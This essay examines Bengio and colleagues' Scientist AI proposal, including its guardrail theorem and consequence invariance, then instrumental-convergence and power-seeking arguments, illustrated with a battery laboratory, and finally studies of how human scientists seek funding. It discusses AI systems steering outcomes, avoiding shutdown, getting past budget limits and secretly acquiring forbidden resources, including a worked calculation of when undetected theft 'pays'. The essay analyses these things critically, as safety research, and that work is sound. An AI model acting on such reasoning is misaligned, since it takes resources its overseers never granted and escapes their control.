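θ must be chosen before the formula can be applied. If θ is the cause of the garnet's poor conductivity, the ten-pellet test is a good choice. If θ is the reason the electrolyte breaks down at the electrode, the same test might be useless. Entropy can't show which θ to study, because it measures the amount of information regardless of its subject. Uncovering a tossed coin yields a full bit, nearly twice as much as the ten-pellet test, and uses no synthesis runs.

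Bengio and colleagues describe the research cycle without saying who chooses θ, the unknown that experiments are meant to reduce uncertainty about. They write of uncertainty over the theories that explain the data, so in practice whoever assembles the data or confines the system to one field makes much of that choice, and in this way still sets the problem.

The calculation also depends on which theories the world model includes. The pellet might conduct badly because moisture has spoiled its surface, not because of the crystal or the grain boundaries. If the world model gives no weight to moisture, the calculated value of the ten-pellet test is still 0.53 bits, even though the test can only help the laboratory choose between two wrong answers. Scientist AI would put no limit on the length of its theories, which should make such omissions less common if the system can find the long ones.

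The formula also ignores how many runs an experiment uses. Each pellet uses one of the laboratory's 100 runs. The table compares the options, assuming that the errors of repeated tests are independent.

| Option | Runs | Expected information gain (bits) | Bits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-pellet test, once | 10 | 0.53 | 0.053 |
| Two-pellet test, once | 2 | 0.12 | 0.059 |
| Two-pellet test, five times | 10 | 0.45 | 0.045 |

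Per run, a single two-pellet test is the best value. But a laboratory that keeps choosing the best value until it has spent 10 runs ends up with less information than if it had done the ten-pellet test at the start. Which option is better depends on how many runs the question deserves, and somebody has to compare it with the laboratory's other questions to decide that. (Choosing a whole sequence of tests at once avoids the mistake, but it means planning over many steps, which brings Scientist AI closer to the systems it is supposed to replace.)

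### Claims and facts

The 2025 proposal assumed that an AI trained to predict would remain only a predictor. In July 2026 LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, published a more formal argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper treats the core of Scientist AI as a single Predictor, which assigns probabilities to statements. A companion network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might account for the data, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are.

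The first requirement concerns the training data. Ordinary language models learn from text as it stands, so they learn to write what people write, including boasts, threats and pleas not to be switched off. The Predictor would instead learn from data that presents direct measurements, the output of executed programs and proven statements as facts. The data would record everything else as claims people made, with the source and date attached. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would become a record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim itself is false.

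The Explainer must treat the truth of a claim as one possible reason someone made it. A paper may report that a garnet conducts well because it does, or because the group measured a contaminated sample. If staff ask whether the garnet conducts well, the Predictor's estimate takes into account other papers and the laboratory's own measurements. If they ask what the next paper on garnets will claim, the Predictor may give quite a different number. A desire stated in the training text is likewise evidence about its author, and the Predictor has no reason to adopt it.

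Nobody has yet shown that this works at scale. The 2026 paper specifies what the sorting of records must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The estimates also depend on the assumption that facts usually explain what people say more simply than other explanations do, which seems more likely to hold for claims about garnets than about politics. Bengio and colleagues would not start from an existing language model, because these have already learned to imitate people, so they would have to pay to train a large model from scratch.

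### Training with no stake in the outcome

LawZero's 2026 paper *The Case for Scientist AI* describes the Predictor as having "a single overarching aim", to model the world accurately and neutrally. The paper uses a simplified example to show that whether this aim is dangerous depends on how developers measure accuracy.

A counter starts at zero and moves one step right or left each turn. Before each move, the Predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right. Publishing a probability between 25 and 75 per cent causes the counter to step right with exactly that probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. If the Predictor always publishes 50 per cent, the counter wanders at random. Another Predictor could publish 75 per cent whenever the counter is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above. The counter would then drift towards 10, and every forecast would still be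 correct.

Suppose developers release several versions and keep whichever has the lowest error. On the usual logarithmic measure, the expected error is 1 bit on a 50 per cent event and 0.81 bits on a 75 per cent event. The developers would keep a version that influences the counter, because doing so makes the counter more predictable.

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by training the Predictor on a fixed dataset. The training objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not reward the Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. It can still learn to forecast those effects.

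They also define a formal property called consequence invariance. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if its answer stays the same when two futures that were equally probable before any evidence are swapped throughout the question. In the example of the counter, left and right are interchangeable, so a forecast of 60 per cent right at position 3 requires a forecast of 60 per cent left at position −3. A Predictor that obeys this rule cannot pull the counter towards 10 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −10.

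Bengio and colleagues point out gaps in this property in their 2026 paper. A Predictor can pull the counter towards zero and still satisfy the rule, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection is stronger where the world has many such symmetries, but they do not analyse how many there are in practice. Garnets and sulfides have dozens of recorded differences, so the rule might do little to stop a system from favouring one. An imperfect Predictor will also tend to break the rule by making lopsided errors, so they require invariance of the training process rather than of the resulting Predictor, though even that is difficult to check from outside.

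A laboratory that uses the Predictor to choose experiments will want to train the next version on the results. The 2026 paper allows this, provided that the results are added as ordinary records in a new training run. Each version therefore influences its successor's training data. Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not reward the current version for manipulating future data, because its own dataset is already fixed. This removes the incentive, but an accidental bias in one version's suggestions could still enter the next version's training data. They assume that the data do not come from anyone trying to engineer an outcome, and they consider it very unlikely that such data would arise by accident.

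### How far the safety argument goes

Removing the reward for steering doesn't guarantee that training will never produce a Predictor that steers. The central theorem of the 2026 paper bounds the chance that it does. It applies to a Predictor behind a guardrail, a check that withholds any answer whose release would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. The harm might be the system copying itself to an outside server, or a concentration of computing resources in one party's hands. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it would raise the odds of the harm past a second threshold. Then

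P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, at any level of fit, among randomly initialised Predictors that fit the data about equally well. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion instead, the bound would allow any probability.

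Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, over 100 critical turns of conversation with each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the same direction. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

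They say that the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure depends on it almost entirely. If a single misconception about how depression develops produced all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1 per cent. In the technical appendix, they allow for something like this, noting that harmful errors can become far less rare if they lie along directions in which Predictors vary easily. The figure's reliance on independence seems to me the weakest point in the argument, because neural networks often make related mistakes for a common reason.

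Neither C nor R can be computed directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors at one level of fit would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it. The argument also requires the guardrail to be adequate when the Predictor's probabilities are exactly what the evidence supports. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an honest Predictor will miss it, and that doesn't count as a failure under the theorem. Readers who doubt that C is small can use a simpler result, in which the system becomes safe as computing power grows without limit, but that result gives no guarantee at any particular stage of training.

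The theorem also doesn't cover single honest mistakes. Sulfide electrolytes can release toxic hydrogen sulfide when they meet moisture, so one wrong estimate about a recipe could injure a technician without any coordination. The headline of LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, is therefore stronger than the theorem. The theorem shows that a hidden agenda is improbable if several unproven conditions hold.

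### The predictor in a loop

All of this concerns the Predictor alone, but a laboratory could easily make it part of a larger system. Suppose a short script keeps a file containing the goal "raise conductivity". Each morning the script queries the Predictor for the recipe most likely to do so, sends that recipe to the furnace and adds the result to the file. The Predictor provides the intelligence, the furnace the affordances, and the file a persistent goal. The Predictor is unchanged, but the whole system is an agent on nearly every account of agency.

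Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent on purpose or by accident, and the 2026 paper repeats the concession. This matters for research because, if Bisht and colleagues are right that autonomous discovery needs a persistent state, laboratories will routinely build this loop.

The 2026 paper's reply is that the agency would at least be visible. Goals and actions would be left to human staff or to code that people can read and audit, while the part that is hard to inspect would remain an honest forecaster. Bengio and colleagues would let the system use tools such as databases and simulations only if the tool helps answer the current question more accurately and its output enters as information, never as training that rewards the Predictor for effects in the world.

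The goal is written in a file, so the head of the laboratory can read "raise conductivity" and delete it, which is an advantage over an agent whose goals are buried in its weights. But honest forecasts don't restrain the script. If the script queries the Predictor about whether 1,000 extra runs would improve its chances, an honest Predictor will answer that they would. The design also lets the surrounding code get ideas from an untrusted agentic model, with the Predictor checking its proposals. That model's goals are still hidden in its weights, so safety then depends on the Predictor's checks.

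The guardrail evaluates one release at a time, so 100 proposals that each fall just under its threshold may add up to something it would have blocked as a single proposal. Bengio and colleagues suggest a cumulative risk budget as one remedy, but they leave the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work. In their 2025 proposal, they add that technical measures can't prevent deliberate misuse without laws and treaties.

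How much such a loop could learn by continuing depends on θ. Suppose the script drops conductivity and runs the most informative experiment each time. If θ is the choice between the two theories about the garnet, the loop can gain at most 1 bit in total. The first ten-pellet test yields 0.53 bits, a second adds only 0.21, and further tests soon add almost nothing. If the staff set θ to "how solid electrolytes conduct", no realistic number of runs would resolve the uncertainty, so every extra run would still be informative.

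## Why an open-ended agenda gives reasons to seek resources

A system that studies how solid electrolytes conduct can always use more runs. An older argument in philosophy and computer science bears on whether the system would then have a reason to take more than people allow. It holds that agents with very different final goals would all do well to acquire resources, since money, energy and computing power help with almost anything. Philosophers call a goal of this kind instrumental, because an agent pursues it for the sake of other goals. They use the term "instrumental convergence" for the claim that many final goals lead to the same instrumental ones. Applied to a research system, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

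1. An open-ended goal is never complete, so further progress always counts as an improvement.
2. More computing power, money or laboratory access raises expected progress on almost any question.
3. A system that plans ahead values whatever raises its later progress.
4. Nothing in the system's objective makes human permission binding.
5. Therefore the system has a reason to take resources that people have not given it.

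The conclusion is only that the system has a reason to seek resources, and other reasons may outweigh it. Premise 1 is true by definition. Premise 2 has exceptions. For example, a mathematician who lacks an idea may gain nothing from a larger budget. Premise 3 depends on how far ahead the system plans, and premise 4 depends on what its developers put into its objective.

### What the battery laboratory gains by investing

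Suppose each synthesis run yields one unit of progress, and the laboratory has its usual 100 runs a quarter. New equipment costs as much as 40 runs and doubles the output of every run from the next quarter on. If the programme lasts one quarter, the laboratory makes 60 units of progress with the purchase and 100 without it. If the programme lasts two quarters, it makes 260 units with the purchase and 200 without it. The last column of the table assumes that the laboratory can buy again each quarter on the same terms.

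| Length of programme | Never buy | Buy once, at the start | Buy every quarter except the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 quarters | 200 | 260 | 260 |
| 3 quarters | 300 | 460 | 580 |
| 4 quarters | 400 | 660 | 1,220 |

No real laboratory can double its output so easily, but the pattern holds as long as a purchase eventually pays for itself. A programme with a known end stops buying one quarter before that end. An open-ended programme has no last quarter, so it has a reason to buy every quarter.

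Now suppose the question needs only 100 units of progress. Without the equipment, the laboratory answers it this quarter with 100 runs. If it buys the equipment, it has 60 units at the end of the quarter and needs 20 more runs in the next, for a total cost equivalent to 120 runs. Buying would be slower and more expensive, however many quarters remain.

So far the system has stayed within its allowance. If the staff let it choose how to use its 100 runs, using 40 of them on equipment breaks no rule. Ordering another 100 runs from an outside laboratory without asking would exceed the allowance, but the first three premises do not distinguish the two cases. If the objective counts only units of progress, an unauthorised run is worth as much as an authorised one. Premise 4 addresses the difference between them.

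### How the argument developed

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called such tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a 2008 talk, is a chess robot. More space, time, matter and energy would help the robot play chess, and the goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who gets hurt when it acquires them.

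Omohundro also needs an argument that AI systems would pursue their goals this consistently. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would travel in circles and waste its resources. He expects that a system able to modify itself would remove such flaws until it behaved like the ideal agent of economic theory, which always picks the action with the best expected outcome. This reasoning is plausible but not a proof, and it concerns systems that can rewrite themselves. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on his Self-Aware Systems website, lists trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways a system might get resources that belong to others. Trade is compatible with respecting permission, and the argument needs premise 4 to get from trade to the other methods.

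*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) is the best-known statement of the thesis. Bostrom argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His case for resources relies on advanced technology. Once machines can turn matter and energy into almost anything, and can collect more of both with very little effort, even a small benefit justifies collecting more. He adds that acquiring more resources may not be worthwhile for agents without such technology, or for agents whose rivals are about as powerful. A system in a battery laboratory is in that position. His argument for unlimited acquisition concerns a hypothetical superintelligence without rivals, so we can infer rather little from it about how many furnaces a laboratory system would seek.

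His wording also fits open-ended research badly. If no finite result completes a goal, more resources can't raise the chance of achieving it, which stays at zero. The argument has to be about expected progress instead, as in the battery example. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the related point that anyone who argues for convergence must explain what it means to "promote" a goal.

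In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) state the resource argument mathematically. They divide the universe into regions. An agent assigns resources to each region, and more resources make more actions available there. The agent maximises the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states and is indifferent to a region whose state adds nothing to that sum.

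Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that uses some resources, returns them and yields new ones. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. They prove that if an agent has done nothing productive in a region to which it is indifferent, it can use spare resources to carry out any cheap lunch there without lowering its total utility. They conclude that an agent will take resources unless its values give it a specific reason not to, which makes premise 4 explicit. They also predict that such an agent would trade with people only while it gained more from trade than from force.

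They acknowledge that the theorems will seem trivial to readers who already accept Omohundro's reasoning. In the model, the agent values only the final state and has no deadline that it didn't choose. In the one-quarter version of the battery example, the equipment isn't a cheap lunch, because the agent can't recover the 40 runs in time.

### The theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) model the world as a Markov decision process, with a finite list of states, the moves between them and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing moves. An optimal policy earns the highest total reward, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's. γ is between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

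They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the current state, R(s) is its reward, and V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from *s*. E is an average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good has one state left, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

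Suppose the battery system can either shut down permanently or continue and settle on garnets, sulfides or polymers. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. A patient system chooses the outcome with the highest reward, which is shutdown in 6 of the assignments and one of the three materials in the other 18. Continuing is therefore the better choice in three times as many assignments as shutting down.

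The theorem generalises this count. It applies when each of two moves leads to a set of states the agent can't reach by any other move. If the first set contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in the second, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour moving to the first set as to the second. This is true for every discount rate, and whatever we believe about the agent's rewards.

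The theorem assumes that the agent acts optimally, which no trained system does, and Turner and colleagues leave learned behaviour to future work. The condition about other moves also excludes many situations in which the agent could change its mind. Most importantly for a research agenda, the theorem concerns keeping options open rather than acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

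More power isn't always better for the agent, either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. When rewards are drawn at random, the move to the higher-power state is optimal only a third of the time, and the other move is optimal the rest of the time, because gaining power can be a detour. Buying equipment is a detour for a laboratory that needs only 100 units.

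### Objections from Thorstad and Gallow

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) raised five challenges to theorems of this kind, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) develops three against Turner's theorem. One is that the theorem suggests agents will avoid shutdown, whereas the worry is that they will take power from people, and only the conjecture connects the two.

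Another challenge replaces the single shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. The same reasoning then implies that most agents would choose to enter Dreamland. In the battery example, we could describe shutdown in ten ways, depending on which harmless process the idle computer runs. Ten of the 13 outcomes would then be forms of shutdown, and 77 per cent of the assignments would favour shutdown. If we reply that a clever agent would value the ten alike because they are practically the same, then we can learn little about what the agent will do by counting states, including in the original example.

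Thorstad's last challenge is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about which values it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Training also doesn't shuffle values at random. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It weakens the argument about the battery laboratory less, because people have told that system what to pursue and we don't need to guess its goal by counting possible ones.

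Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts the assumption of random desires but reaches a different result. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. But he finds that she is biased towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her desires as they are, and towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia is offered five prizes, one a day, and can take only one, she has a one-in-five chance of liking the first best, so she will probably wait.

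An agent biased towards having more choices later won't necessarily seek resources, or even survival. In Gallow's example, Sia chooses between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. The bias favours roulette because roulette can lead to more choices.

The results differ partly because they make different assumptions about what an agent can desire. Gallow notes that Turner and colleagues, like Benson-Tilsen and Soares, use "small worlds", descriptions of outcomes that leave out some information, such as what the agent did to bring them about. In his own "grand worlds", Sia can also care about the act itself. For a research system, "the electrolyte conducts well" is a small-world outcome, and "the electrolyte conducts well and staff approved every run" is not. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that the system's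 objective contains only small-world outcomes. Gallow reasonably says that we can't assume this about an arbitrary mind. But developers don't draw a research system's goals at random, and an objective that measures only conductivity is easy to write.

Both philosophers also object to the step from "useful" to "pursued". Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much time and probably fail. We can put such costs into the battery example. Suppose the programme lasts ten quarters and the staff forbid equipment purchases. If the system obtains the equipment secretly in the first quarter, at no cost in runs, it expects 1,900 units instead of 1,000. Let *p* be the chance that staff notice and end the programme after that quarter, leaving 100 units. The theft then pays if

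1,900 − 1,800*p* > 1,000,

which means if *p* is below 50 per cent. If the staff instead let the system buy the equipment out of its allowance, it can get 1,860 units honestly, and theft pays only if *p* is below about 2 per cent. A legitimate way to invest removes most of the reason to steal, although the objective still gives permission no weight of its own.

Thorstad adds that the scale of the ambition matters. Many people pursue money, few rob banks and almost nobody seeks to rule the world, but an argument for existential catastrophe needs agents that want power on that last scale. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic, noting that a state may seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because it places some value on people elsewhere. They regard the exact strength of convergence arguments as still unsettled. A system that orders 100 unauthorised runs is seeking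 very little power by Thorstad's standards, but it is already a problem for a laboratory. His objection therefore mostly doesn't apply to the claim that an open-ended agenda can lead to resource-seeking on this smaller scale.

He also doubts that capable systems would take their instructions so literally. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that a model can supply the limits its user left out, but it is weak evidence about premise 4, because answering a question about limits is much easier than keeping to them when they stand between a system and its result. How real research agents behave is a better test.

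### What it costs to remove a premise

Premise 1 does not hold for a bounded task. Staff would ask for a garnet that passes a written conductivity threshold, grant 100 runs, and treat the task as finished when a sample passes. In Gallow's example, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, so hoarding resources would only keep you waiting.

However, the end point needs careful wording. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, then check again. If each round of tests cut the remaining doubt to a twentieth, the doubt would fall from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent and then 0.0125 per cent, but would never reach zero. Unless using more resources has a downside for the agent or it has a better use for its time, it has a reason to keep testing. So the staff should also specify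 how much certainty is enough, for example two passed tests at an outside laboratory.

The drawback of bounded tasks for research is that somebody has to divide each large question into pieces with end points. The question of how solid electrolytes conduct, for example, has no threshold to pass. If run 63 gives a strange reading unrelated to a task's threshold, the system has no reason to follow it up. The anomaly then goes uninvestigated until a person notices it and writes a new task, which is a serious loss in a field where the best questions come from anomalies.

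Short planning horizons weaken premise 3. Bengio and colleagues list them among the ways to reduce the risk from AI agents, along with narrow knowledge and a limited scope of action. Turner's framework gives some support. In its main example, with rewards drawn independently from the same distribution, an agent that cares only about the next step is no more likely to move towards the larger set of options than towards the smaller one.

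Mild impatience doesn't remove the reason to invest. In an open-ended battery programme, buying the equipment is worthwhile unless each quarter's progress counts for less than about 29 per cent of the previous quarter's. The comparison is the same in quarter 50 as in quarter 1, because future costs shrink along with future gains. Bostrom makes the same point about discounting and the colonisation of space. A hard cut-off at the end of the quarter does remove the reason to invest. Over four quarters, the laboratory would lose 260 units compared with allowing a single purchase, and 820 compared with allowing repeated purchases. Staff can recover much of this by buying the equipment themselves and giving it to the system to use one quarter at a time.

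Extra runs that produce results this quarter are still valuable to a system that plans one quarter ahead. If staff would discover the unauthorised order only after the quarter ended, the consequences would not affect the system's plan. The cut-off therefore discourages saving and investing but can make immediate overspending more attractive, unless something else rules it out.

A fixed budget makes it harder for the system to act on the conclusion, but leaves all four premises in place. A limit of 100 runs that exists only in the system's instructions depends on the system giving them weight, which it does not do under premise 4. If the purchasing software rejects order 101, the limit doesn't depend on the system's objective. The system still has a reason to get past it, though, and Omohundro expects a sufficiently intelligent system to treat barriers as problems to solve. Staff also have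 to set the budget before they know what the research will find, so a laboratory that makes its best discovery on run 98 has only two runs left to follow it up.

The remaining option is to make respect for permission part of the goal, which removes premise 4. Suppose the developers subtract three units for each unauthorised run. This deters the system at first, when a run yields one unit. After two equipment purchases, a run yields four, and breaking the rule brings a net gain of one. Thorstad calls a more dangerous version "rapid swamping", in which achieving a goal becomes valuable enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering people. A safer rule gives no credit for results from unauthorised runs, however productive they are.

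Under that rule the system can still plan for years, invest its allowance and ask for more, so this remedy gives up the least research of the four. The system loses whatever work it could have done while waiting for an answer, and staff have to read the requests. But the rule is hard to get right. Bengio and colleagues compare specifying acceptable behaviour to writing laws without loopholes, and they warn that a system can behave as intended in training and testing but turn out in use to have learned a different goal. Even a system that has learned exactly this rule would have a reason to get approval by any means the rule doesn't exclude. Approval for 100 more runs is worth at least 100 units to it, and staff will probably base their decision on the system's own forecast of what those runs would achieve.

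## How human scientists seek autonomy and resources

Human scientists need approval to spend other people's money, and they work hard to get it. Those who choose their own questions compete for grants, staff and instruments, so an AI that chose its own questions might do the same. Researchers have measured how scientists behave, whereas the general argument that almost any goal gives reasons to seek resources is abstract. But the analogy is imperfect because scientists have several motives for seeking resources, and software may not share them all.

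### Free choice of problems, and competition for money

*The Republic of Science*, a 1962 essay by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, is a classic argument for letting scientists choose their own problems. Polanyi imagined a group assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. A supervisor can't direct them piece by piece, because nobody can foresee where each piece will go. They do best working in sight of one another, so that each person can respond to what the others have just fitted. Polanyi thought science works the same way. Each published result changes which problems look solvable, and the scientists closest to it notice first. An authority that assigned the problems would lose this knowledge.

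In Polanyi's republic of science, individual scientists choose their own problems, but the shared judgement of scientists determines who gets posts, publications and grants. They judge work by how plausible, valuable and original it is.

In *Laboratory Life* (1979), the sociologists Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described how scientists win support for their research, drawing on Latour's two years of observation at the Salk Institute. They found a cycle in which a good paper earns a scientist recognition, recognition helps to win a grant, and the grant pays for the staff and equipment that produce data for the next paper. They compared the scientist to an investor and claimed that the cycle's only ultimate aim is to reinvest what it yields. If they are right, scientists keep seeking resources whatever question they are working on.

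American scientists spend a lot of time on their grants. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of research institutions and federal agencies, has repeatedly surveyed scientists who lead federally funded projects. According to slides from the National Academies, respondents in each of the first two surveys reported spending 42.3 per cent of their research time on administrative requirements. Virginia Commonwealth University (VCU, 2020) later reported 44.6 per cent for its own investigators and 46.6 per cent for a comparison group.

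The surveys also covered duties such as getting approval for research on people and animals, so these figures include time spent on oversight as well as fundraising. Response rates were also low. Only 6,081 of the 23,325 scientists invited to the first survey answered (Rockwell, 2009, *The FDP Faculty Burden Survey*). Those most annoyed by paperwork may have been the most likely to reply.

The same competition took place on a much larger scale over the Superconducting Super Collider. In 1983 an advisory panel of physicists recommended that the US government abandon a partly built collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, and build a far more powerful one. The new machine would have sent protons around an 87-kilometre tunnel in Texas. Its supporters lobbied Congress for a decade, and Steven Weinberg, a Nobel laureate, made the case to general readers in *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992).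 Philip Anderson, a fellow laureate who studied solids, testified against it because he thought other branches of physics deserved the money more.

The estimated cost rose from about 4.4 billion dollars to more than 10 billion, and Congress cancelled the project in 1993. By then the government had spent about 2 billion dollars and dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Many American physicists went on to work at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, whose collider found the Higgs boson in 2012. Finding the Higgs had been one of the main reasons for building the Texas machine. The physicists asked openly for billions of dollars and stopped when Congress refused.

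### What scientists give up for freedom

Scientists who valued money above everything else would take the best-paid job they were offered. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, surveyed biologists who were looking for permanent work, most of them finishing postdoctoral posts. He analysed 166 job offers made to 66 biologists who had each received more than one research offer. Comparing offers made to the same person let him separate the effect of the job on pay from the effect of the person's ability.

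Stern found that when the same scientist received several job offers, employers who allowed publishing offered about 25 per cent less pay than those who didn't. The average offer was a little over 60,000 dollars, so permission to publish cost a scientist roughly 15,000 dollars a year. The discount disappeared when he ignored who had received each offer. He attributes this to ability, since better scientists tend to get both more pay and more freedom.

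Stern's evidence on the freedom to choose projects is weaker. Of 53 biologists who ranked their offers, only 16 said the best-paid job was also the most flexible about projects. Jobs that let people continue their earlier research paid less, but this result was not quite statistically significant after he controlled for the type of employer. The publishing result is also fragile, because over 90 per cent of the offers permitted publishing, so the estimate depends on perhaps a dozen that did not.

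Even if both results are right, they concern personal income. A biologist who takes a pay cut to keep working on a favourite protein may still want the largest laboratory available. Stern's data can't settle this because jobs with cutting-edge equipment paid more, but that pattern did not hold when he excluded academic posts.

### Scientists with secure funding

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) studied scientists who had both freedom and money in *Incentives and Creativity*. Most academic life scientists in the United States depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government funder that pays for specific projects, typically for three to five years. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private non-profit, instead funds "people, not projects". It appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them drop an unpromising line of work without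 asking permission.

The study compared 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a group of early-career prize winners who relied on grants, mostly from the NIH. After adjusting for earlier differences between the groups, Azoulay and colleagues found that the Howard Hughes scientists published 39 per cent more papers, and almost twice as many among the most-cited 1 per cent. They also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. The topics of their papers changed more too, which suggests they used their freedom to take risks.

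They also applied for fewer grants, averaging 3.2 applications for the NIH's standard research grant between 2003 and 2008, against 5.1 in the comparison group. Secure funding seems to have reduced their efforts to get more, though they still applied. An investor like the one Latour and Woolgar describe would have had a reason to keep applying at the same rate.

The study has two large limitations. The institute chose its scientists for their promise, and no statistical adjustment can fully correct for that. The scientists also received generous research budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists on NIH grants. Azoulay and colleagues argue that the terms of the funding explain the difference, but their data can't cleanly separate the effect of freedom from the effect of money.

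This freedom was conditional. The institute ended 15.5 per cent of appointments after the first term and about 28 per cent of the remainder after the second. Successful papers noticeably raised the chance of renewal only at the second review, so scientists had time to fail before the institute judged them on results.

Azoulay and colleagues also describe how the geneticist Mario Capecchi proposed three projects to the NIH in 1980. The reviewers liked two of them and strongly recommended that he drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH funded the grant anyway, and Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project. It worked, and the reviewers of his 1984 renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

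Capecchi used only money the NIH had given him, but he spent it on a question its reviewers had advised against. He knew he would lose his funding if the project failed. The story is memorable because he succeeded, and we can't infer from it how many scientists ignored similar advice and produced nothing.

### How much it costs to change a scientist's question

Funders can also use money to try to redirect scientists' research. The NIH sometimes sets aside 2 to 3 million dollars for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse, and invites applications. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to move scientists away from their existing work. Myers measured how closely each invitation matched a scientist's earlier publications and looked at who applied.

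Similarity mattered far more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, being in the top percentile of similarity affected applications roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. In his online appendix, Myers estimates that changing direction by one standard deviation matters as much to a scientist as a fourfold rise in expected funding.

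That is a small change. His example is a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One possible next project is a dengue vaccine, also tested in monkeys. A project one step further away is a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus. Most people outside the field would say the virologist was still doing the same job.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) estimated that getting scientists to change their research topic by 30 per cent takes roughly 4 million dollars in expected funding, much more than a common NIH grant provides. He also compared scientists with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years.

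This result counts against the idea that scientists care only about credit and grants, since they would then go wherever funders were paying. But it doesn't prove that they are devoted to their questions. Myers points out that a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than 100,000 dollars, and that specialised knowledge is hard to transfer to another topic. A scientist may stick with a question because changing it would waste a decade of preparation.

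### Three explanations

The simplest explanation for why scientists seek resources is that they need them to get answers. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The impact of DOGE's funding cuts on biomedical research* (2025), former NIH director Monica Bertagnolli describes the typical grant proposal as a list of what the work requires, such as salaries, supplies and equipment. The Super Collider also fits this explanation. Physicists wanted to study collisions at energies that no existing machine could reach, and after they lost their own laboratory, many pursued the same question at another.

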